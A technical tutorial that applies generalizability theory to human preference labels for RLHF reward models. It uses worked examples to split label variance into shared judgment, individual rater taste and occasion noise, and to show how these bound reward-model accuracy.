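# Decomposing variance in human preference labels to bound reward model accuracy

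## Preference labels, reward models and measurement error

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers build one by showing people two responses to the same prompt, asking which is better, and fitting the program to many thousands of these choices. They use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that pushes a language model toward responses people prefer. But people often disagree about which of two responses is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Their choices therefore contain measurement error, which affects both training and evaluation because developers fit the reward model to these choices and also grade it against them.

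Generalizability theory, a method psychologists developed for test scores, splits the variation in a set of measurements by source. Applied to human preferences, it can help answer where the variance in people's choices comes from, how accurate a reward model can be given that variance, and how many people are worth paying to judge each comparison.

### Collecting labels and training on them

A rater compares two responses to the same prompt, which form a response pair. The rater's choice is a preference label, coded +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the other mentions how light "interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". Most raters would agree on this pair. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a pair from ChatGPT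 whose responses are very close in content, which gives a rater little basis for choosing. In either case the label is only relative, since the rater picks the less bad response even when both are wrong.

Interfaces differ in how much they let a rater express. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has offered a button for ties. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one. Developers mostly discard the strength of a preference before training and keep only its direction. Llama 2's developers at Meta did use the strength, requiring a wider gap between reward scores when the preference was stronger, but the Llama 3 team dropped this method after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

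Preference labels are expensive. A contract that Lambert considers small costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches, and buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Paying for a second label on an existing response pair leaves less money for labeling new pairs.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, the formula becomes

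P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The reward model computes r. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labels. The loss is 0.31 when the response the rater chose scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Developers typically make only one pass through the data, since more passes risk fitting the quirks of individual labels.

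The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater. If ten raters label the same response pair and seven choose A, the average loss over the ten labels is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), where d is the difference in scores. This is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, at d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The best fit is the same whether seven in ten people firmly prefer A or all ten waver and each would pick A 70% of the time. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data, and a fitted score difference cannot answer it.

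Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on labelled response pairs held out of training. Accuracy is the share of those pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. A model that matches the rater on 720 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 72%, and random guessing would get about 50%. Because the rater's choice counts as the correct answer, disagreement among raters limits how high accuracy can go. On the pair that splits raters seven to three, a model that scores A higher is still marked wrong against three labels in ten.

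Even a reward model at that accuracy ceiling may not be good for training a language model. Lambert, who calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", points out that developers fit reward models to classify preferences, but their goal is a better language model.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest way to describe disagreement is to have two raters label the same response pairs and count how often they choose alike. Take 20 pairs in which response A always comes from a newer language model and response B from an older one, with these invented results:

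| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 picks A** | 11 | 4 |
| **Rater 1 picks B** | 2 | 3 |

The raters agree on 11 + 3 = 14 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would happen anyway. Rater 1 picks A 75% of the time and rater 2 picks it 65% of the time, so if both chose at random at those rates they would still agree on 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines it, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

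κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.29.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here the observed disagreement is 6/20 = 0.30. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 40 differ. The pool has 28 labels for A and 12 for B, so this probability is 2 × 28 × 12 / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.43, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.43 ≈ 0.30. With two raters and complete data, the two coefficients are nearly equal. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with any number of raters and when some raters skipped some pairs, as in most real annotation.

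Chance correction makes kappa depend on how the responses are named, even when the names are arbitrary. Suppose the developer swaps the names A and B on a random half of the 20 pairs. Neither rater's choices change, so raw agreement is still 0.70. But each rater now picks "A" about half the time, so chance agreement falls to about 0.50 and kappa rises to about 0.40. A published kappa for preference labels is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also explains how the responses were named. Raw agreement does not depend on the names. It estimates the inter-rater agreement *a*, the probability that two different raters choose the same response.

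Neither kind of coefficient can detect an error that the raters share. If both raters favour whichever response comes first on the screen, that bias will make them agree more often. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends showing the pair again in the opposite order, because a rater with this bias will then contradict their earlier choice. A more basic limitation here is that an agreement coefficient is a single number, which measures how much raters disagree but doesn't identify the source of the disagreement.

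### Generalizability theory

Psychologists had the same difficulty with test scores. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace classical test theory, the older treatment of measurement error, to the English psychologist Charles Spearman at the start of the twentieth century. In that theory an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and the reliability of a test is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. The theory combines all sources of error in E, but a student's low essay mark might be due to a harsh teacher, an unlucky topic or a bad morning, which have different remedies.

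Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the alternative, generalizability theory, in 1963. Their article, which Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call the first on the subject, redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations that could have been used instead. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, names Ronald Fisher and Cyril Burt among the people whose work between 1920 and 1955 influenced the idea, and dates most of the basic theory to technical reports from 1960 and 1961. However, Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date its beginning to 1972, when Cronbach, Gleser, Rajaratnam and Harinder Nanda published the book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

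The standard teaching example is about essays. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a module first printed in 1992, describes an investigator who wants to measure how well students write. Each student writes on several topics, and several raters, such as teachers, mark each essay. The students are the objects of measurement. The topics and raters are facets, which are sets of similar conditions under which a measurement could take place. The investigator decides which conditions count. One investigator might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another might accept only high school teachers, so the first study's results may be of little use to the second investigator.

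If every teacher marks every essay, the design is crossed, but if each student's essays go to a different set of teachers, teachers are nested within students. Nesting is convenient, but it loses information because you can no longer tell from a low mark whether the teacher is harsh with everybody or just dislikes this student's writing.

A facet is random when the conditions in the study represent a much larger pool, for example when any of a thousand teachers could have done the marking. It is fixed when the conditions in the study are the only ones of interest.

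In place of a true score, each student has a universe score, which the 1972 book describes as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". With both facets random, that is the student's average over every topic and every teacher in the pool. Nobody ever observes it. An actual mark differs from it for reasons that the investigator can write out one by one:

mark = overall mean + student + topic + teacher + student × topic + student × teacher + topic × teacher + residual.

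The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. The student × teacher term, for instance, is what remains when a teacher marks a student higher or lower than the student's general level and the teacher's general severity would predict. Each term varies from mark to mark, and its variance is a variance component. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the components add up to the total variance of single marks. Brennan supplies hypothetical values, from which the shares follow by division:

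| Source | Variance component | Share of total | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.25 | 39% | Differences in writing proficiency |
| Topic | 0.06 | 9% | Topics that are harder for everyone |
| Teacher | 0.02 | 3% | Teachers who are harsher with everyone |
| Student × topic | 0.15 | 23% | Students who do better on some topics than on others |
| Student × teacher | 0.04 | 6% | Teachers who rank the students differently |
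| Topic × teacher | 0.00 | 0% | Teachers who are harsher on particular topics |
| Residual | 0.12 | 19% | The three-way interaction and everything else |

A generalizability study estimates such components from data. A decision study then uses them to calculate how precise a planned measurement would be, without collecting new data. Averaging over several conditions divides a component by the number of conditions. With three topics and two teachers, the student × topic component falls from 0.15 to 0.15/3 = 0.05, the student × teacher component from 0.04 to 0.02, and the residual from 0.12 to 0.12/6 = 0.02. The total error in ranking students is therefore 0.09. The generalizability coefficient, which corresponds to reliability in classical test theory, is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

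That sum omits the topic and teacher components because they don't affect the ranking. A harsh teacher who marks everyone, for example, lowers all the marks equally. If the school compares marks with a fixed pass mark, both components must be included, and the corresponding coefficient is 0.68.

Decision studies show where effort is wasted. With three topics and two teachers, each student receives six marks. If the six marks instead come from six teachers marking a single topic, the ranking error is 0.15 + 0.04/6 + 0.12/6 ≈ 0.18, for a coefficient of only 0.59. Six topics with one teacher give an error of 0.15/6 + 0.04 + 0.12/6 = 0.085, for a coefficient of 0.75. Adding teachers helps little because most of the error comes from the topics.

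The coefficient also depends on what the investigator wants to claim, even when the marks stay the same. Suppose the three topics are the only ones that matter, so the topic facet is fixed. A student's knack for those topics then counts as part of what the test measures. Universe score variance rises to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, ranking error drops to 0.04, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. Brennan explains that fixing a facet narrows the universe, which makes it easier to generalize to.

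The amount of variance that raters contribute differs greatly between studies. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* describes a California science assessment in which three raters scored five practical tasks. The variance components involving raters were all close to zero except the residual, which was 0.148. The student × task component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for students. Brennan attributes the raters' agreement to good training and well-defined scoring rules, and contrasts it with studies from 1912 and 1913 in which the grades for the same school essays ranged widely. People can also add variance before anyone assigns a score. In a study of 20 disaster survivors that Shavelson and Webb describe, two interviewers questioned each survivor and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivor × interviewer component was 1.82, almost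 as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors. Generalizability theory does not predict which of these cases preference labels will resemble, so their variance components have to be measured.

In preference data, the object of measurement is the response pair rather than the student. Its universe score is the average label, between −1 and +1, that all raters in the population of interest would give it. The essay equations need some changes because a preference label has only two possible values and each prompt has its own response pairs.

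## A variance model for choices between two responses

### The terms of the model

Every student in the essay example could write on every topic. A response pair, by contrast, belongs to a single prompt, since two answers to a question about tax law cannot also answer a request for a poem. Response pairs are therefore nested within prompts. Raters are crossed with both, because any rater could judge any pair. The equation for one preference label is

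label = mean + rater + prompt + pair within prompt + rater × prompt + rater × pair + occasion noise.

Each term is a difference between averages. Suppose a developer compares a new system A with an older system B and codes a label +1 when the rater picks A's response. One prompt asks for a Python function, and a rater judges one response pair for it. Doubling a share of choices and subtracting 1 gives the average label, so picking A 60% of the time is an average of 0.20. With invented numbers, the rater's label might break down like this:

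| Term | Averages behind it | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | All raters pick A 60% of the time over all pairs | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rater | This rater picks A 65% of the time over all pairs | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prompt | All raters pick A 75% of the time on pairs for this prompt | +0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rater × prompt | This rater picks A 75% of the time on this prompt, but the terms so far predict 80% | −0.10 | 0.50 |
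| Pair within prompt | All raters pick A 85% of the time on this pair, against 75% for the prompt | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rater × pair | This rater would pick A 70% of the time on this pair, but the terms so far predict 85% | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Occasion noise | Today the rater picked B | −1.40 | −1.00 |

The rater might like A's friendlier tone in general (rater) but find its code over-commented (rater × prompt). System A may be better at Python than B (prompt), and in this pair its function handles an empty input that crashes B's function (pair within prompt). The rater dislikes the library that A's function imports (rater × pair). On most days the rater would have picked A, but today they picked B for some reason outside these components, perhaps because they were tired or misread a line.

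The name for that last term comes from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* summarizes their scheme, level noise is a consistent difference between judges, pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle specific cases, and occasion noise comes from passing factors such as fatigue. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Separating it works better for preference labels, because a rater's lasting tastes and lapses have different remedies.

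*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for human labels of any kind. In one example, two annotators each judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times, which is stable disagreement about an item. In another example, an annotator calls a remark offensive on the first trial and inoffensive on the second. Their model also has a term for ambiguous items, which nobody can label consistently. The equation for preference labels has no such term, but an ambiguous response pair is still recognizable because its universe score is close to 0 and its occasion noise is large.

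Occasion noise differs from the residual in the essay model because a label can only be +1 or −1. The rater in the table has an average label of 0.40 on this pair. The noise is therefore +0.60 on the 70% of occasions when they pick A and −1.40 on the other 30%, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84. In general the variance is 1 − m², where m is the rater's average label on the pair. It is 0 for a rater who always gives the same label and 1 for a rater who picks each response half the time. The occasion noise component is the average of 1 − m² over all raters and pairs. The noise variance depends on the other terms, but the noise is still uncorrelated with them, so the variance components add up to the total as before.

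### How coding moves variance between the terms

The variance components depend on which response is coded as +1. If +1 always means system A, as in the table, the prompt term shows where A does better and the rater term shows who favours A. This helps a developer find the kinds of request that the new system handles badly.

When raters choose between two responses, the rater term can reflect a preference for one system or one side of the screen. It can't reflect severity, because a rater who has to choose can't be harsh on both responses. In studies where people rate one thing at a time, a rater's average is harder to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a listener with high average ratings may really find voices attractive or may only use the top of the scale. The paper therefore infers personal taste from the interaction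 alone.

If +1 means a preference for the response shown first, and the order was random, the mean is the average position bias and the rater term shows how much raters differ in that bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) illustrates why random order matters. Its human annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, a mean of about −0.05. They may have been more impressed by the response they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. The mean alone can't separate these explanations.

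Showing the same pair in both orders can reveal position bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models on multilingual data, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. The human evaluators were more than 90% consistent on average, so position could have decided only a small share of their choices. AI judges may be more prone to this bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions and the majority of GPT-4.1-mini's on 17 of 29. Treating each question as a response pair and counting ties against the first response gives the two judges averages of 0.45 and 0.17. The rater term captures gaps between such averages, although a difference of four questions in 29 could easily be due to chance.

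A reward model has no use for either kind of coding. It receives two responses and has to score the better one higher, whichever system wrote it and wherever it appeared. The natural choice is to toss a coin for each response pair to decide which of the two responses counts as +1, and to apply that assignment to every rater's label on the pair. A rater who always picks system A then has a label of +1 on about half the pairs and −1 on the rest, for an expected average of 0. The same is true of every prompt and of every combination of a rater with a prompt. By symmetry, the mean, rater, prompt and rater × prompt terms are all zero, apart from chance imbalances in a finite dataset, and the equation shrinks to

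label = pair + rater × pair + occasion noise.

The total variance is also known in advance. A label of +1 or −1 always has a square of 1, and the mean is 0, so the variance is exactly 1. Each component is therefore also a share of the total. (An analyst who codes labels 1 and 0 instead gets components a quarter as large, with the same shares.)

The variance from the terms that vanish does not disappear. Under random coding, the pair component is the average squared universe score, and squaring removes the sign that the coin assigned. That average equals the squared mean plus the prompt and pair components from the coding by system. By the same argument, the new rater-by-pair component is the sum of the rater, rater × prompt and rater × pair components. Invented numbers show the effect on a single set of labels:

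| Quantity | +1 means system A | +1 assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean (not a variance) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pair within prompt | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Rater | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rater × prompt | 0.06 | 0 |
| Rater × pair | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Occasion noise | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total variance | 0.91 | 1.00 |

From the same data, one analyst could truthfully report that pairs account for 30% of the variance (0.27/0.91) and another that they account for 46%. The 46% figure is the relevant one for a reward model, because learning to recognize A's better answers should also count toward its performance.

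Under random coding, prompts affect only the size of the remaining components. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, with components of 0.80 for pairs, 0.10 for rater by pair and 0.10 for occasion noise. The other half ask for poems, with components of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50. The components for the whole dataset are the averages, 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30. No prompt component shows the difference between the two kinds of prompt, so an analyst has to compute the components separately for each kind to find it.

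Random coding also leaves position bias in the data, and the order in which the software displays each pair determines which variance component the bias enters. In the extreme case, raters always pick the first response. If the software shuffles the order at every showing, their choices vary between showings and count as occasion noise. If each rater has their own fixed order for each pair, the choices are stable but differ between raters, which looks like personal taste. If everyone sees the same order, the raters agree perfectly and all the variance goes to the pair component, as though the responses differed in quality. Shuffling at every showing is safest because it never turns the bias into apparent agreement.

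Much of the rater-by-pair component can be systematic. A rater who likes short answers, for example, contributes to it on every pair whose responses differ in length. If the developer recoded the labels so that +1 meant the longer response, much of that variance would move into the rater term. A model given the rater's identity could predict it, but a shared reward model could not. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, points out that a variance component gives the size of individual differences but not what they consist of. He compared models of personal taste on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people mostly agreed on which end of each feature was better but weighted the features differently. For artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on abstract versus figurative work. In both cases, 10 to 20 judgments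 were enough to improve predictions of a new person's ratings. None of these datasets contained choices between AI responses, but the results are a reason not to call the rater-by-pair component noise.

### From agreement to variance components

Under random coding, two agreement rates determine all three components. The derivation uses the product of two labels on the same response pair, which is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. If the labels come from two different raters, they match with probability *a*, so the average product is *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

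The same average can be worked out from the model. On a pair with universe score u, each randomly drawn rater has an expected label of u, and the two choose independently, so the expected product is u². Averaging over pairs gives the mean of u². Because u itself averages 0 under random coding, the mean of u² is the variance of the universe scores. Hence

pair component = 2a − 1.

Now let one rater label the pair twice. The labels match with probability *s*, the rater's self-agreement, so the average product is 2s − 1. This rater has an expected label of m on both occasions, and the expected product is m². The mean of m² is the variance of everything that stays the same when the rater returns to the pair, which includes both the shared judgment and the rater's own taste:

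pair component + rater-by-pair component = 2s − 1.

The total is 1, so what remains is

occasion noise = 1 − (2s − 1) = 2 − 2s.

Subtracting the pair component from the stable part leaves 2(s − a) for the rater-by-pair component.

If a = 0.73 and s = 0.85, values chosen for illustration and not measured, the pair component is 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. The stable part is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, so the rater-by-pair component is 0.70 − 0.46 = 0.24, and occasion noise is 2 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.30. The pair component is less than half of the variance even though raters agree on nearly three pairs in four, because two raters choosing at random would agree half the time and only agreement above that level counts.

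Cohen's kappa equals the pair component when the names of the responses are random. Chance agreement is then 0.50, so kappa is (a − 0.50)/0.50 = 2a − 1. This is why kappa rose to about 0.40 in the earlier example with 70% raw agreement after the developer shuffled the names A and B. Stanford AIMS Lab describes kappa as playing the role of a generalizability coefficient for raters. For randomly coded choices, both equal the share of the variance in a single label that other raters would reproduce.

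The identities also hold for a single pair if the mean square replaces the variance. The pair on which seven raters in ten choose A has a universe score of 0.40, so it contributes 0.16 to the pair component, and two raters agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If each rater always repeats the same choice, s = 1 and the remaining 0.84 is all rater by pair. If every rater picks A 70% of the time, s = 0.58 and the 0.84 is all occasion noise. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same minimum in both cases, but asking the same raters again would distinguish them.

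Both identities assume that choices are independent. If raters discuss a pair before choosing, they will agree more often, which inflates *a* and makes the pair component too large. If a rater remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent, *s* rises and variance moves from occasion noise into the rater-by-pair component. A rater who changes their standards between the two showings has the opposite effect. The raters must also be a random sample from the population of interest. If they are all software engineers, *a* is the agreement rate among software engineers, and the pair component includes any tastes that engineers share but other people don't.

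In theory, *s* is at least as large as *a*, and *a* is at least 0.50, though either inequality can fail by chance in a small sample. The first holds because, for each pair, u is the average of m over raters, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of u² therefore can't be larger than the mean of m².

### Components that a design cannot separate

To compute all three components, a developer needs labels from different raters on the same pair and repeated labels from the same rater. Most preference datasets have neither. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that in reward modelling any given response is typically compared with another only once. With a single label per pair, the total variance is 1 and no part of it can be assigned to anything. The illustrative case shows what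 other designs would yield:

| Labels on each pair | Pair | Rater by pair | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several raters, twice each | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Several raters, once each | 0.46 | 0.54 together with occasion noise | — |
| The same single rater, twice | 0.70 together with rater by pair | — | 0.30 |
| One rater, once | 1.00 for all three together | — | — |

When several raters each see a pair once, *a* is known and *s* is not. Self-agreement could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1, so the 0.54 could be all taste, all inconsistency or any mixture of the two. More raters would make the estimate of 0.46 more precise but would not show how much of the 0.54 is taste and how much is inconsistency. Stanford AIMS Lab finds the same problem when AI models answer each test question only once, because a model's unusual strength on a question is then indistinguishable from a lucky guess.

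The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with both extremes. Sun and colleagues describe an interpretation in which each response has a true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater always picks the response with the higher total. All the randomness then comes from which rater the developer draws, so s = 1, and the components for a = 0.73 are 0.46, 0.54 and 0. Sun and colleagues also mention that one can derive the same formula by placing the randomness in the comparison itself. If all raters share the same scores and each comparison is independently random, the components are 0.46, 0 and 0.54. A developer would therefore attribute the 0.54 to diverse opinion under the first interpretation and to error under the second.

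Researchers who study taste in faces and voices solve the problem by having each person rate every item twice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* and *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* both use the beholder index, which the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp based on generalizability theory. The index is the variance from private taste divided by all the variance that is not residual. In the illustrative case it would be 0.24/0.70 = 0.34, so private taste would account for about a third of the variance in what raters consistently express.

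If one person labelled the whole dataset, repeated labels could be used to estimate that person's occasion noise, but not to separate their lasting tastes from the pair component. The stable share of the variance would be 0.70, and a developer who took it for shared judgment would overstate the correct figure of 0.46 by about half.

Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of one". His main example is an essay test with a single topic, where students' general writing ability can't be separated from their skill at writing on that topic. With the essay components given earlier, a test with one topic and one teacher would appear to have a coefficient of (0.25 + 0.15)/0.56 = 0.71, when the true figure for essays in general is 0.25/0.56 = 0.45. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does repeating the study with a different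 topic each time, since every repetition has the same flaw.

A similar problem arises in preference datasets when each prompt has only one response pair. The prompt term merges with the pair term, and the rater × prompt term merges with the rater × pair term. Under random coding this doesn't matter, because both prompt terms are zero. It does matter when +1 means system A. In the invented example, the developer would see a single component of 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. If A won on the Python prompt, the developer couldn't tell whether A is better at Python or B had produced an unusually poor response. Adding thousands of new prompts with one pair each wouldn't separate these explanations. Brennan's suggestion for essays also applies here: the developer could run a smaller additional study with at least two pairs per prompt to estimate roughly how the combined component divides, then apply that division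 to the main dataset.

How raters are assigned to pairs can also merge terms. In most annotation projects, different raters work on different pairs. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, shows for essays that if each topic has its own set of raters, the rater component merges with the rater × topic component, and the student × rater component merges with the residual. For preference labels with +1 meaning system A, a developer could then no longer distinguish raters who favour A everywhere from raters who favoured it on the few pairs they saw. Random coding again avoids this problem because it has no rater term to estimate.

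### Observed and latent scales

The components so far describe the labels themselves, which is the observed scale. Statistical software often fits a logistic or probit model instead and reports components on a latent scale. These models assume that a rater has a hidden leaning towards one response, which can be any number:

leaning = pair + rater × pair + momentary error.

The rater picks the response coded +1 if the leaning is above zero and the other response if it is below. The momentary error is normally distributed with variance 1 in a probit model. In a logistic model it follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29, which *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* calls the distribution-specific variance. The Bradley–Terry model is the logistic version in which the pair term is the difference in scores and there is no rater term.

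The same raters and pairs have different variance shares on the two scales. The conversion between the scales is exact for the probit model with normally distributed terms. If the leanings behind two labels have correlation ρ, the labels match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, a standard result for the normal distribution. Solving for ρ, with the angle in degrees, gives ρ = sin(90° × (2 × agreement − 1)), where agreement is the probability that the labels match. For two different raters, ρ is the pair share on the latent scale, which is sin(90° × 0.46) = 0.66 in the illustrative case. For one rater on two occasions, ρ is the stable share, which is sin(90° × 0.70) = 0.89.

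| Component | Observed scale | Latent scale (probit) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Rater by pair | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Occasion noise | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Occasion noise is almost three times as large on the observed scale because a label records only the direction of the leaning. On a close pair, where the leaning is near zero, a tiny momentary error can reverse the choice and flip the label from +1 to −1. Stanford AIMS Lab, which works through the same conversion for test answers, notes that this added noise is greatest when each outcome has a probability near one half.

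Geneticists use an approximate formula for this conversion because many traits in animals and plants are either present or absent. *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* gives the observed share as the latent share multiplied by t²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the trait is present and t is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. With random coding, p is 0.50 and the factor is 0.399²/0.25 ≈ 0.64. The latent pair share of 0.66 then becomes 0.42. The exact value is 0.46, which is higher because the formula counts only the part of the observed variance that increases linearly with the leaning. The approximation is more accurate for small components.

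Moving from the latent scale to the observed scale can create interactions. Suppose a rater's liking for system A adds 0.5 to the leaning on every pair. In a probit model, this raises the probability of picking A from 50% to 69% on an evenly matched pair, but only from 98% to 99% on a pair where A is already strongly favored. The effect belongs entirely to the rater term on the latent scale, where it is constant, but part of it counts as rater × pair on the observed scale because it varies from pair to pair.

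Some analysts leave the error variance out of the latent total, which changes the shares far more. Chew and colleagues fitted a logistic model of when annotators depart from the consensus, using a dataset in which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The variances were 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for trials. Items account for 0.55/0.69 = 80% of the total of these three variances, but 0.55/3.98 = 14% when the total includes the logistic error variance of 3.29. A published percentage from such a model means little to readers who don't know which total was used.

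A reward model's accuracy is the share of its choices that match the labels, so the observed components limit it. The latent scale is more useful for comparing datasets, because the observed components depend on how closely matched the response pairs are. Suppose a developer replaces the illustrative pairs with closer ones, such as responses from two versions of the same system, and the latent pair variance falls by half while the raters' tastes and momentary errors stay the same. With the error variance set to 1, the latent variances for pairs, tastes and errors change from 6.07, 2.11 and 1 to 3.03, 2.11 and 1. Converting back gives observed components of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37. Inter-rater agreement falls from 0.73 to 0.66, and self-agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.82. Someone who saw only the labels might attribute these drops to less careful raters rather than harder choices.

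## Estimating the components from real annotation designs

So far we have calculated the components from known agreement rates. A developer has only a table of labels, usually with some missing, and must estimate the components from a limited number of pairs and raters.

### Analysis of variance on a complete table

The oldest method works best on a fully crossed table, in which every rater labels every response pair. This invented table has six pairs, four raters and random coding:

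| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| **Pair 2** | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| **Pair 3** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| **Pair 4** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.00 |
| **Pair 5** | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| **Pair 6** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

The overall mean is 0 and every label squared is 1, so the squares of the 24 labels add up to 24. Analysis of variance divides this sum among the pairs (rows), the raters (columns) and a residual. Each row mean averages four labels, so the pairs account for 4 × (1² + 0.5² + 1² + 0² + 0.5² + 0²) = 10. Each column mean averages six labels, so the raters account for 6 × (0.33² + 0.33²) = 1.33. The residual is the remaining 12.67.

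Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. The degrees of freedom are 6 − 1 = 5 for pairs, 4 − 1 = 3 for raters and 5 × 3 = 15 for the residual.

| Source | Sum of squares | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 10.00 | 2.00 | residual + 4 × pair | (2.00 − 0.84)/4 = 0.29 |
| Rater | 1.33 | 0.44 | residual + 6 × rater | (0.44 − 0.84)/6 = −0.07 |
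| Residual | 12.67 | 0.84 | residual | 0.84 |

The expected values are those Stanford AIMS Lab gives for AI models answering test questions, with pairs replacing models and raters replacing questions. If no pair had a better response, the row means would still differ by chance, and the pair mean square would equal the residual mean square on average. Real differences between pairs add four times the pair component, because each pair's four labels share a universe score. Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving for the component gives the estimates in the last column.

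The residual of 0.84 combines the rater-by-pair component with occasion noise. If each rater labelled each pair twice, the differences between a rater's two labels would give another mean square that estimates occasion noise alone.

The estimated variance for raters is −0.07, although a true variance can't be negative. Random coding makes the true rater component zero, so an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero through ordinary sampling error. The usual remedy is to report zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, did so before computing its reliability coefficients. In designs with more facets, it matters when negative estimates are replaced, because the solution for one component uses the estimates of others. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*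 (2026), which had 31 effects to estimate, kept negative estimates during the calculation and replaced them with zero only in the reported results. An analyst who averages estimates from many small datasets should also keep the negative ones, since replacing them with zero makes the average too high.

### Logistic mixed models

Analysis of variance becomes awkward when many cells are empty, as they are in most preference datasets. A mixed model can use whatever labels exist. The logistic version, with +1 meaning that system A wins, is

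log[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β + u(pair) + v(rater).

Here β is A's overall advantage, u is a pair's departure from it, and v is a rater's general liking for A. The model treats u and v as crossed random intercepts drawn from normal distributions with mean 0. The software estimates β and the two variances by maximizing the probability of the observed labels, averaged over the possible values of the intercepts.

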